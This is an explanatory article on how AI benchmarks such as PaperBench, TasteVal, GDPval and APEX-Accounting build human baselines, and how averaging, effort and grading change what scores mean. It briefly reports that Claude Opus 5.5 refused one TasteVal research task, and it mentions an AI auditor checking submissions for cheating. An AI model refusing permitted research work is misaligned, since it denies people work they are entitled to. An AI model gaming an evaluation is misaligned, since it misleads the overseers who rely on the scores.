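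The researchers worked part-time over four weeks and logged their hours, including time when experiments ran unattended. After the first week, the PaperBench team graded the three attempts at each paper and let only the best one continue. One of the four remaining attempts ended at 24 hours, so the headline result covers the other three papers. On those, the researchers averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 averaged 26.6%.

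The team also graded snapshots of the work, including o1's at 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. The model led at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, while the participants were probably still trying to understand the paper. But it improved little after the first hour, and people overtook it after 24 hours. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2025) had found a similar pattern in *RE-Bench*. People narrowly beat the best agents when both had eight hours, and scored twice as high when both had 32 hours in total across separate attempts.

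### What the 41.4% measures

The human score averages three attempts, so at most three people produced it. Each was the best of three attempts at a paper after a week, whereas o1's score averages three runs. Starace and colleagues publish every score from o1's 12-hour runs on all 20 papers, which gives a way to estimate the effect of choosing the best. Those runs average 24.4%, but the best of three on each paper averages 29.8%. If the longer runs varied as much, choosing the best would raise o1's score by about five points. That is a little over a third of the gap, so people would still be ahead.

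Neither side replicated much of the research:

| | Code | Execution | Matching results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |
| o1, 36-hour runs | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |

People scored 41.4% mostly by writing code that the AI judge considered correct, so the score doesn't mean that they reproduced 41.4% of the findings. The low figure for results is not surprising, since Starace and colleagues estimate that a full replication takes an expert at least several days.

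The breakdown also helps interpret scores on PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades the code without running it. o1 scored 43.4% on this version. It is fairer to compare this with the 72.4% that people earned for code than with their overall 41.4%, although the 72.4% covers only three papers. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a subset of Code-Dev and stopped its agents after an hour, because the original agents had gained little after that. This saves money but leaves no matching human score for comparison. A one-hour limit chosen for o1 may also be too short for later models.

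Participants could use AI assistants, so the baseline measures how people performed with the tools of early 2025. The same people would probably score higher with today's assistants.

### One coder for people and models

In PaperBench, someone who picks the right experiment but programs slowly gets a low score. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) designed *TasteVal* to measure only the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them, which they call experimental research taste. They divide the work between a Researcher, which can be a person or the model under test, and a Coder, which is always an agent running Claude Opus 4.8.

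The Researcher describes an experiment in words. The Coder writes the program, runs it on one H100 processor and reports what happened, without offering conclusions or suggesting what to try next. Nobody tells the Coder whether a person or a model wrote the description. Other AI models check the messages in both directions and reject any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions.

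The eight tasks are secret, to keep them out of training data, but the paper includes an example task that isn't in the benchmark. The Researcher has about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score depends on how well the trained model predicts unseen text in each language. A sensible first experiment is to give every language an equal share with no filtering, then compare later selections with the result.

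Each attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. The 40 hours include only time when the GPU is busy, so time the Researcher spends thinking between experiments counts only towards the 120-hour limit.

### The 24 experts

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people whose research experience was directly related to the tasks and who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before the task began, they paid each participant to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review, knowing only roughly what the problem would be. Participants could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, a stricter rule than PaperBench's. The rule is needed because the baseline would otherwise partly measure another model's taste.

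At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, for a total of 24 attempts. The median expert worked for 67 hours, and none reached the 120-hour limit. The best attempt on each task became the expert baseline. The timing comparisons in the paper's appendix use the least GPU time that any expert needed to reach a given score. The baseline can therefore combine several people's work even on one task, and no single expert is likely to match it on all eight.

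Jaffe and Sherburn say the variation between experts was large. They plot the range from the 30th to the 70th percentile but don't list individual scores, so it is hard to tell how far the best expert was ahead of a typical one. If the gap is wide, a baseline from two or three people depends heavily on who happened to accept the job.

Some of the experts' difficulties came from the setup. The best human attempts averaged 5.6 rejected experiment descriptions, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. About three-quarters of the rejections across all human attempts were for vagueness. The rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten GPU hours, so people seem to have learned to brief the Coder better. Rejected experiments use no GPU time, and Jaffe and Sherburn don't consider them clear evidence that the setup held the experts back.

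In a check of whether the setup holds models back, Opus 4.8 performed about as well working through the Coder as writing all the code itself. No expert tried the tasks without the Coder, though, and people who are used to reading their own code and logs may be held back more than a model is.

### The compute multiplier

TasteVal's main measure compares how much GPU time the experts and the model need to reach the same score. If s is the lower of their two final scores,

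$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU hours the expert baseline needs to reach } s}{\text{GPU hours the model needs to reach } s}$$

The side with the lower final score counts as having used its full 40 GPU hours. In the paper's example, the expert finishes with a normalised score of 1 and the model first reaches that score after 20 GPU hours, so the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model had instead finished with a score the expert reached after ten hours, its multiplier would be 10/40 = 0.25. The model o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts needed about three GPU hours to match the score it reached in 40.

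The model in the paper's example keeps improving and finishes at 1.5. This has no effect on the compute multiplier, but Jaffe and Sherburn report final scores separately. The two measures can differ a great deal, as in this invented case:

| GPU hours | Expert | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.50 |
| Compute multiplier | 1 | 2 | 2 |
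| Final score | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.50 |

Progress usually slows towards the end of a run, so a slightly better method can reach the expert's final score many hours sooner. Model A does this and finishes only 5% ahead. The real results look more like Model A than Model B:

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
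| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |

The choice of measure also changes how fast models seem to be improving. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. The compute multiplier trend is relevant to a laboratory that is short of GPU time, and the final score trend to someone who only needs the best result after 40 hours.

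Opus 5.5's multiplier is partly indirect. Once a model has passed the experts' best score, a direct comparison shows how quickly it got there but not how much further it went. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5, then convert the result into expert units using other models that they can compare with both Opus 5 and the experts. The conversion factor varied up to ninefold between tasks. The 2.3 is therefore a less direct measurement than the 2 in the example, where one can read both times off the curves.

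### Does Opus 5.5 exceed the experts?

Both of Opus 5.5's intervals lie above 1. They account for chance in the choice of tasks and in the model's runs, but they treat the experts' curves as fixed, even though a different 24 people could have produced a different baseline. If stronger experts had lowered the multiplier by 13%, the bottom of its interval would have reached 1. For the final score, a 1% drop would have been enough.

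With so few tasks, a single one can change the overall multiplier substantially. Opus 5.5 refused one task, so its multiplier of 2.30 comes from the other seven. It was almost the same, 2.25, when Jaffe and Sherburn scored every model and the experts on those seven. But multipliers on individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, and the overall multiplier is their geometric mean. A tenfold drop on one of the seven tasks would divide it by the seventh root of ten, about 1.39, and lower it from 2.30 to 1.66.

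Three other models in the table also have multipliers above 1, which looks like support for the result. It is weaker support than it seems, because all four faced the same experts on mostly the same tasks. If the experts on one task were unusually weak, every model would benefit. (An error that inflates all the multipliers equally would not change the doubling time, just as with METR's task lengths.)

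Cheating is an unlikely explanation, because an AI auditor flagged none of Opus 5.5's official submissions. However, the auditor was also based on Opus 5.5, and people reviewed only the submissions it flagged.

The baseline favours the experts because it compares their best attempt on each task with the model's average over six runs. A typical expert would have been easier to beat, so Opus 5.5 probably did better on these tasks than most of the people who tried them. It is much less certain whether it would also beat the best of a larger or differently chosen group.

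### Equal GPU time and unequal money

An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the Coder and GPU time. An expert's attempt cost $9,123, about 32 times as much. GPU time accounts for about $100 of each figure. Most of the difference is the expert's time, since 67 hours at the paper's rate of $119 an hour costs about $8,000.

The unequal spending makes Opus 5.5's result stronger. For the price of one expert attempt, a laboratory could run the model 32 times and keep the submission with the best validation score, which would probably beat an average run. Spending more on thinking within a run may also help. When a modified scaffold made Opus 5 think longer between experiments, its compute multiplier rose by 38% and its cost by 53%. However, the interval around the 38% gain includes no improvement.

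Jaffe and Sherburn also plot scores against spending for four tasks. Opus 5.5 consistently outscored the best expert at lower cost, so it has no expenditure horizon within the budgets they observed. METR's agents had one on the NanoGPT speedrun, but they used older models and were trying to improve a heavily refined record, whereas TasteVal's tasks were new to everyone.

The two human studies matched different things:

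| | PaperBench | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 3 by people, 3 by o1 | At least 2 by people, 6 by each model |
| Human result used | Best of three after one week | Best attempt |
| Hardware | One A10 (an A100 for four human attempts) | One H100 |
| Time | 48 hours for people, 36 for o1 | 40 GPU hours for both |
| Programming | People and o1 wrote their own code | Opus 4.8 wrote all the code |
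| AI help for people | Allowed | Not for designing or interpreting experiments |

No study can equalise hours, hardware and money all at once, and in PaperBench the winner depends on which is equalised. A 12-hour run of o1 cost about $400, which would pay for four hours of a person's time at the $100 an hour that Starace and colleagues assume for an expert grader. At four hours of human work, o1 was still ahead, but people were ahead when each side had 36 hours or more. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 leads with equal GPU time and also with much less money, so the ranking doesn't depend on which of the two is equalised.

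### Research without a score to follow

TasteVal's researchers can see a validation score after every submission, whereas in real research people often have to work out for themselves whether they are making progress. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks without the validation data or the exact scoring rule, and Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant. The experts had not attempted these versions, so the 0.54 compares a model without this information to people who had it, and they would presumably also do worse without it.

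The transcripts suggest one advantage people may have in such conditions. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

TasteVal also gives everyone a problem to solve, so it doesn't test the choice of problem. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared the answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The human reference in *TASTE* is agreement with colleagues, so a model would lose marks for spotting a good proposal the researchers had undervalued. The benchmark also keeps only judgements the researchers felt strongly about, which probably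 makes the human figure higher than it would be for ordinary decisions.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses later publications as the standard instead of asking for opinions. Models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote proposals, which the benchmark compared with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This method compares a model with a whole field instead of one researcher, and it gives no credit for a good idea that nobody in the field pursued.

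## GDPval and APEX-Accounting: comparing models with working professionals

A program can score the language models that researchers train in TasteVal, but it can't reliably judge a legal memo or a sales presentation. One alternative is to collect professionals' finished work and ask other professionals to compare a model's version with it. OpenAI's GDPval does this for 44 occupations, including lawyers, financial analysts and registered nurses. Mercor's APEX-Accounting covers only accounting and turns experts' answers into checklists.

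### Finished work as the reference

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of the US economy. Within each sector, it includes the mainly computer-based occupations that account for the most wages. The tasks were contributed by people with at least four years' experience in those occupations, and 14 years on average. Applicants had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten were accepted.

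Each professional supplied both the task and its reference solution. An industrial engineer, for example, might provide drawings of a work area, a request to redesign it, and the finished redesign. A model's redesign has to be as good as the engineer's but can differ from it, since there are many good ways to lay out a work area.

The full GDPval set has 1,320 tasks. Each went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. One reviewer had to come from the same occupation and confirm that a colleague could do the task with the material provided. The reference still has an advantage, because the person who did the work also wrote the request and knew exactly what it meant.

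The requests are also more complete than many real ones, so a model doesn't have to work out what someone wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

The professionals reported how long the work had taken and were not timed. Reviewers checked their figures, and Patwardhan and colleagues multiplied the hours by the median US wage for the occupation. The paper gives two different sets of averages for the 220 public tasks without explaining why they differ. The analysis of cost savings uses 404 minutes (6.7 hours) and $361, while the summary of the tasks gives 9.49 hours and $398. Half the tasks take five hours or less, but a few very long ones raise the average, and the longest takes 100 hours. The dollar values are probably too low, because people this experienced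 usually earn more than the median.

### The win-or-tie rate

Other professionals from the same occupation grade submissions for the 220 public tasks. They see the request, the files and two or more unlabelled submissions, which they rank. One comparison takes over an hour on average. Each model does every task three times and three people grade each submission, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding is imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

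The usual score is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the grader considers the model's work at least as good as the professional's:

$$\text{win-or-tie rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{ties} + \text{losses}}$$

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best rate in the original study, 47.6%. GPT-5.4 later reached 83%, according to the web article *GPT-5.4 Matches Human Experts Across 44 Professional Occupations*. OpenAI did not include a GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026).

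A rate of 50% is often described as parity with professionals, because if a model and a professional do equally good work and graders never call a tie, each should win half the time. However, each task has only one professional submission to compare against, and a different professional might have submitted better or worse work.

Ties also move the parity point. Here are three invented sets of 100 comparisons with the reference work:

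| Who is being compared | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win-or-tie rate | Rate if a tie counts as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 30 | 20 | 50 | 50% | 40% |
| A second, equally good professional | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60% | 50% |

Model B wins or ties 50% of its comparisons but loses five for every three it wins. With 20% ties, a professional compared with an equally good one would score 60%. If a share t of the comparisons are ties, this parity score is (1 + t)/2. GPT-5.4's 83% is therefore above parity unless about two-thirds or more of its comparisons were ties, which seems unlikely.

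Human graders often disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues count two matching verdicts as full agreement, a tie against a win or loss as half, and a win against a loss as none. By that measure, human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Two graders picking winners at random would agree 50% of the time.

If the disagreements are random mistakes, they pull every score towards 50%. Leaving ties aside, graders who pick the worse piece of work 18% of the time would agree with each other about 71% of the time. A model that truly did better work on 90% of tasks would win only 76% of its comparisons (0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18). Some of the disagreement is probably a matter of taste, though, and in those cases neither piece of work may be truly better.

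### A loss can still be usable work

A model that wins or ties on 50% of tasks may do far more than half of them acceptably. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to review a sample of GPT-5's losses. They judged about 29% of the losses unfit for use, including 3% that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred the model's work. In the rest, nearly half, the model's work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

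Suppose a model loses 50 of 100 comparisons, and its losses are unfit for use about as often as GPT-5's. About 15 of them would be unfit for use, leaving usable work on about 85 tasks. This assumes all its wins and ties are usable, but a model can beat a professional's work when both are poor.

Appearance also affects which output wins. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for its formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was more accurate but lost mainly because of formatting errors. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. A prompt telling it to check its files before submitting them removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. GDPval scores shouldn't be read as measures of accuracy, because an accurate but badly formatted document can lose to a well-presented one.

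How often a model wins also determines how much time it could save. Patwardhan and colleagues imagine a professional who lets the model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the whole job again if it isn't good enough. If w is the model's win rate, the expected time is

$$\text{model's time} + \text{review time} + (1 - w) \times \text{professional's time}$$

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, about 90 times as fast as a professional, who took 404 minutes. Reviewing its work took another 109 minutes, and its win rate was 39%, so the professional would have to redo the other 61% of tasks. The average total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes per task, which is only 1.12 times as fast as the professional working alone. With a win rate of 83% and everything else unchanged, the total would be about 182 minutes, or 2.2 times as fast. Even if the model always won, the work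 would be only about 3.6 times as fast, because someone would still have to review it.

The formula understates the savings because it treats every loss as work to redo from scratch, although nearly half of GPT-5's losses were usable. But it also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses, which would reduce the savings.

### The Remote Labor Index: what a client would accept

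*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) also uses finished work as the reference, but its graders answer a different question. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI bought past projects from freelancers, for an average of $41 each, and added others to reach 240. The projects include 3D models, animations, architectural plans and video games. On average, each originally took 28.9 hours and cost $633.

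Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's delivered work. Three evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which a majority judge that the AI's version would be accepted and meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's.

The Remote Labor Index's automation rate also counts wins and ties, but a tie is easier to get than in GDPval. A GDPval grader who finds the professional's report slightly better can mark the model's report as a loss. In the Remote Labor Index, slightly less polished work from the AI still counts if it meets the brief equally well and the client would accept it. If the freelancer's work has minor flaws, evaluators allow similar ones in the AI's work.

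Despite the more lenient rule, the best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of only 2.5%, or about six projects. The projects are much longer than GDPval's tasks, and many require media that the agents couldn't produce or check well. About 36% of the AI deliverables were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded content writing and related categories, partly because AI could already do many of those projects, so the index isn't a random sample of freelance work. The agents tested are more than a year old, so the 2.5% isn't a reliable estimate for current models.

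Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. But nearly all the AI work was bad, and two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94). The follow-up checks are stronger evidence that the evaluations were reliable. Mazeika and colleagues audited every accepted project, and two of them reviewed a sample of 50 projects without finding any good work that evaluators had rejected. The team expects agreement to fall as AI work improves.

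GDPval first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Rubrics suit accounting better, since an account balance is either right or wrong.

### How accountants wrote APEX-Accounting

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies. Each company is at the end of a month, when accountants "close the books" by checking that the company's records are complete and consistent. Mercor built the benchmark with Ramp, which has its own accounting agent. The 42 accountants who worked on the benchmark had a median of 11 years' experience, and about half had worked at one of the four largest accounting firms.

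Each company's files in APEX-Accounting contain deliberate contradictions, which were recorded in a list. For each task, an expert wrote a request, solved it, and wrote a rubric of pass-or-fail criteria, about 14 on average. Each rubric, unlike those in PaperBench, comes with a worked answer that meets every criterion. The criteria cover only the final answer, so correct intermediate steps earn no credit by themselves.

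Mercor (2026) says in its launch post that accountants wrote every transaction. But Benchek and colleagues report that most of the files were filled with synthetic data, and that experts specified and reviewed the contents.

One public task involves a law firm that pays some costs on behalf of its clients. The firm had recorded $23,500 in outside attorneys' fees as its own expense, when it should have recorded them as money advanced for a client. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model confirmed that the balances matched and found a minor labelling error, but never opened the document showing that the $23,500 was in the wrong account. It met 11 of the 24 criteria (46%) even though it missed the error the task was designed to test for, and a supervisor might well have considered the whole answer wrong.

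An AI model marks the answers. To test it, three experts judged 1,687 criteria, and the model matched their majority verdict on 97.1% of them. The experts agreed with each other far more often than GDPval's graders did, probably because they were answering narrower questions:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | One professional's finished work | A freelancer's delivered project | An expert's answer and rubric |
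| Question for the grader | Which piece of work is better? | Would a reasonable client accept this version? | Does the answer meet this criterion? |
| Agreement between people | 71% | 94.4% | 92.8% |

Claude Fable 5 had the best score in the paper. It met 56.4% of the criteria but got only 9.5% of the tasks completely right on a single attempt. By late September 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page listed Claude Opus 5.5 in the lead with 61.8% of the criteria met and Claude Opus 5 with 54.5%. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* page lists 100 tasks and a top score of 71.5%, so it probably describes a different version of the benchmark.

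These scores are low partly because Mercor selected for difficulty. The accountants had written 599 candidate tasks, and models did well on many of them. Mercor kept the companies whose hardest tasks three leading models did worst on. The models would presumably have scored higher on a random sample of the original tasks.

People did much better in a small check. Independent experts who had never seen the tasks solved 20 of them using only the request and the company's files. Their answers matched the reference on 273 of 276 criteria (98.9%), and all three differences were in one task. Benchek and colleagues present this as a test of the answer key, but it is also the closest thing the benchmark has to a human baseline. They don't report how long the experts took.

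### Twelve accountants and four simplified tasks

The 12 junior accountants in Barton's October 2026 study for Mercor averaged 37%, which is surprising given the 98.9%. They worked on simplified versions of four APEX-Accounting tasks. Claude Opus 5 got a perfect score on all 20 of its attempts at these simplified tasks, but it meets only about half the criteria on the full benchmark.

The accountants had to find the right numbers in a company's files, do the calculations and produce a table of results. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helped them, but the model's perfect scores left no room for improvement, so Mercor compared the model with unassisted accountants instead.

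Barton puts the cost of each criterion met at $10.35 for the accountants and $0.21 for the model, a ratio of 49. Part of this gap comes from the accountants' errors. If they had met every criterion in the same time, their cost would have been about $3.83 per criterion (0.37 × $10.35), still 18 times the model's.

Inexperience may explain some of the low score, but "junior" is slightly misleading. All 12 were licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years' experience, more than GDPval's minimum. The task writers had expected experience to help, but only from 30% of the criteria met by a junior accountant to 55% by a mid-level one.

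The accountants hadn't seen the files before and had no colleagues to ask. In a real job, someone who closes the same company's books every month knows its practices and where its records are. METR's contractors faced a similar disadvantage compared with the maintainers of its code. Claude Opus 5 hadn't seen the files either, but models can search a large folder quickly. The independent experts in the 20-task check also started without background, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation.

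Time pressure is harder to assess, because Barton's summary doesn't mention a time limit or how the accountants were paid. Some may have run out of time or patience. Others may have missed a hidden contradiction and stopped because they thought they had finished.

The scoring probably matters a great deal. Barton explains that the tasks were originally meant to stump models and came to include requirements that build on each other, so one overlooked number could ruin a score. For example, if an accountant misses a single $4,000 invoice, the total expenses, the profit, the amount still owed and the comparison with the budget will all be wrong. If six of ten criteria depend on that invoice, this one mistake reduces the accountant's score to 40%. In an office, a reviewer who noticed the missing invoice could send the work back, and the accountant might correct it in a few minutes.

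One task writer told Mercor that the hidden traps were realistic, but that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results". The wide range of scores, from 0% to about 90%, fits that explanation. The 37% is best read as what these accountants achieved alone, in one sitting, on work where small errors compound. It doesn't mean that junior accountants get 63% of their everyday work wrong.

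Barton also argues that some benchmark tasks, including these accounting tasks, have become too hard for one person to complete without many hours and help from other experts. The 20-task check suggests otherwise, at least for experts with enough time. Mercor could settle this by giving the four simplified tasks to experienced accountants and timing them.

### Mercor's interests and the limits of four tasks

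Mercor recruits professionals to create evaluations and data for AI companies, and its benchmark page invites companies to work with it. It benefits from a headline about AI outperforming accountants, but also when models do badly on the full benchmark, because that suggests developers need more tasks written by experts. This doesn't make either result wrong, and Barton is open about many of the study's limits. But Mercor chose the tasks, simplified them, recruited the accountants and published the results, so an independent replication would be valuable.

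Four tasks is also a very small sample. The model presumably attempted each task five times, so its 20 attempts show that it is consistent on those four tasks, not that it can do 20 different ones. A model that could reliably do only 47% of similar tasks, and always failed the rest, would still have about a 5% chance of being able to do all four tasks in a random sample (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). By the usual 95% standard, the perfect record therefore doesn't rule out a success rate of about half on other tasks of this kind.

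The tasks cover a narrow part of the profession. The full benchmark already leaves out tax and audit, and Mercor removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask for more information. Barton acknowledges that the study didn't test client communication or knowing which questions to ask. An accountant who noticed a strange $23,500 entry at work could ask the person who recorded it, but study participants had to work out the answer from the files.

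## How people, effort and averaging change what a score means

The human figures in the earlier sections come from newcomers, contest entrants, hired specialists and professionals' reports of their own working time. The table compares how the evaluators obtained these figures. A dash means a point doesn't apply or is unclear.

| Benchmark | Source of the reference | People measured per task | Time | Pay | AI tools | Statistic | Failed attempts |
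|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Merged fixes | None | Estimates only | – | – | Pass or fail | – |
| τ-bench, Terminal-Bench | Task authors' solutions | None | – | – | – | Pass or fail | – |
| KernelBench | Ordinary PyTorch code | None | – | – | – | Speedup | – |
| OSWorld | Computer science students | Probably 1 | Limit not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Success rate | Count as 0 |
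| ARC-AGI-3 | Members of the public | About 10 | 30 minutes per game | $115–140 per session, $5 per finished game | – | Median action count | Left out |
| METR's HCAST | Software professionals | About 3 successes | Up to 8 paid hours | $50–100 an hour, plus bonuses | Banned | Geometric mean time | Left out |
| MLE-bench | Past Kaggle contestants | Dozens to thousands of teams | Often weeks or months | – | – | Medal cut-offs | Weak entries stay in the ranking |
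| NanoGPT speedrun | Contributors who set records | 2 interviewed | 142 remembered hours for six records | Valued at $150 an hour | Used for some records | Cost per 1% gain | Left out |
| PaperBench | Machine-learning PhDs and PhD students | 3 | Up to 48 hours | – | Allowed | Average of the best attempt per paper | Weaker attempts stop after a week |
| TasteVal | Machine-learning researchers | 2 or more | 40 GPU hours | About $119 an hour | For coding only | Best attempt | Weaker attempts left out |
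| GDPval | Experienced professionals | 1 | 7 to 9.5 hours on average, self-reported | – | – | Win-or-tie rate | Only finished work enters |
| APEX-Accounting | Accounting experts' answers | 1, on a sample of 20 tasks | – | – | – | Share of criteria met | – |
| Mercor's accountant study | 12 licensed accountants | – | Mostly 30 minutes to 3 hours | – | None | Mean share of criteria met | Earn partial credit |

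These differences can occur within a single paper. For its human reference on ARC-AGI-3, *VISTA* uses the median action count among people who completed a level. On AI GameStore, another set of games, it uses the median score among everyone who played. A player who gets stuck can therefore lower the human reference on AI GameStore but does not affect the one on ARC-AGI-3. On BabyVision, a set of visual puzzles, the reference is the accuracy of 16 adults who all had at least a bachelor's degree.

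### What reports of human baselines leave out

Wei and colleagues drew on research in measurement theory and AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines, then used it to review 115 of them. They argue that poor methods and documentation undermine many claims of "super-human" performance.

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 101 papers that introduced benchmarks made up of questions about images. Of these, 51.5% had no human evaluation, and another 27.7% gave a human score without the number of participants. The remaining 21 papers reported how many people took part. Only one mentioned a time limit. Kang and colleagues point out that the original studies may still have been careful, but readers can't tell from the papers.

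They also tested how much such details matter by having 153 people answer 960 of these questions under different conditions. People who saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question got 66.9% right. People who read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first group and six beat the second. No agent benchmark limits people to 80 milliseconds, but a short deadline on a long task could lower a human score in a similar way.

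STREAM is a reporting standard for developers' tests of whether their models could help with chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set a minimum for human baselines and a higher standard for full credit:

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How the evaluators recruited them, and any likely bias |
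| Results | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, reasons for choosing the statistics, and differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the evaluators motivated people, and the time a typical question took |
| No human baseline | The reason, and another way to interpret the score | Support for the reason, and the main uncertainties of the alternative |

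McCaslin and colleagues think much of the standard would suit other fields. OSWorld's baseline would fall short of the standard's minimum for both people and conditions, while ARC-AGI-3's would do much better.

At a minimum, reports should arguably disclose any differences between the human and AI tests. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added expert scores to Google's published results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. But they disclose that on one of the six, a virology test, the experts had to select every correct answer while the model had to pick only one.

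The mismatch could be large. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the easier version of the virology test, but 35% and 44%, respectively, on the harder one. A reader who compared a model's 59% with people's scores on the harder version would overestimate the model, no matter how many people took the test.

### Which humans?

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. The comparison would cover ten mental faculties, such as attention, memory and social cognition. People and systems would get the same instructions, answer format and tools, and a system's result would be the percentage of people it outperforms.

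A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample on each. Burnell and colleagues also describe a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty, which could match almost anyone in the sample. They say that the sample's maximum would be a somewhat stronger test but that its uncertainty is hard to estimate.

TasteVal, GDPval and METR hired specialists instead. Comparing a system with specialists helps show whether it can do a particular job as well as the people who do it now, while comparing it with a representative sample helps show whether it has the general abilities of an educated adult.

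A model can rank very differently against all adults than against people who do the work professionally. Benchek and colleagues put the number of accountants employed in the United States at close to 1.6 million, about 0.6% of the country's adults. If every accountant were better at accounting than everyone else, a model at the 99th percentile of all adults would still be worse than every accountant. Burnell and colleagues don't propose judging professional work by comparison with all adults, and they say their tests can't replace testing a system on the work it will do.

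Specialists are also a poor reference for claims about people in general. A model that loses to TasteVal's experts could still design better experiments than nearly everyone else. "Expert" needs a definition too, because the average score of Mercor's licensed accountants would be a misleading measure of what the best accountants can do.

For dangerous capabilities, specialists are often the more useful comparison. Reed and colleagues explain that a model's failure to match experts can help rule out a risk. The comparison works only if the experts know the relevant subject and try hard. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a poorly motivated group sets an artificially low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

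### Five people, four human scores

Suppose five people attempt a task and score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A model scores 0.6.

| Statistic | Human reference | Model's score divided by the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.54 | 1.11 |
| Median | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| Second best | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Best | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The model is 20% ahead of "human performance" or 33% behind it, depending on how the human scores are summarized, and both figures are calculated correctly. The mean estimates the expected score of a randomly chosen member of the group these people represent. The median is the middle person's score, so one very bad or very good attempt barely affects it. The best score shows what at least one person could do. ARC Prize's original rule used the second-best score, so a standard counted only if at least two people reached it.

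Leaving out weak attempts can reverse the result. If the person who scored 0.2 gives up and the evaluators drop that attempt, the mean of the other four scores is 0.625, which is higher than the model's 0.6. Their median is 0.6, the same as the model's score. ARC Prize's current rule takes the higher of the two middle results, so it would set the reference at 0.7.

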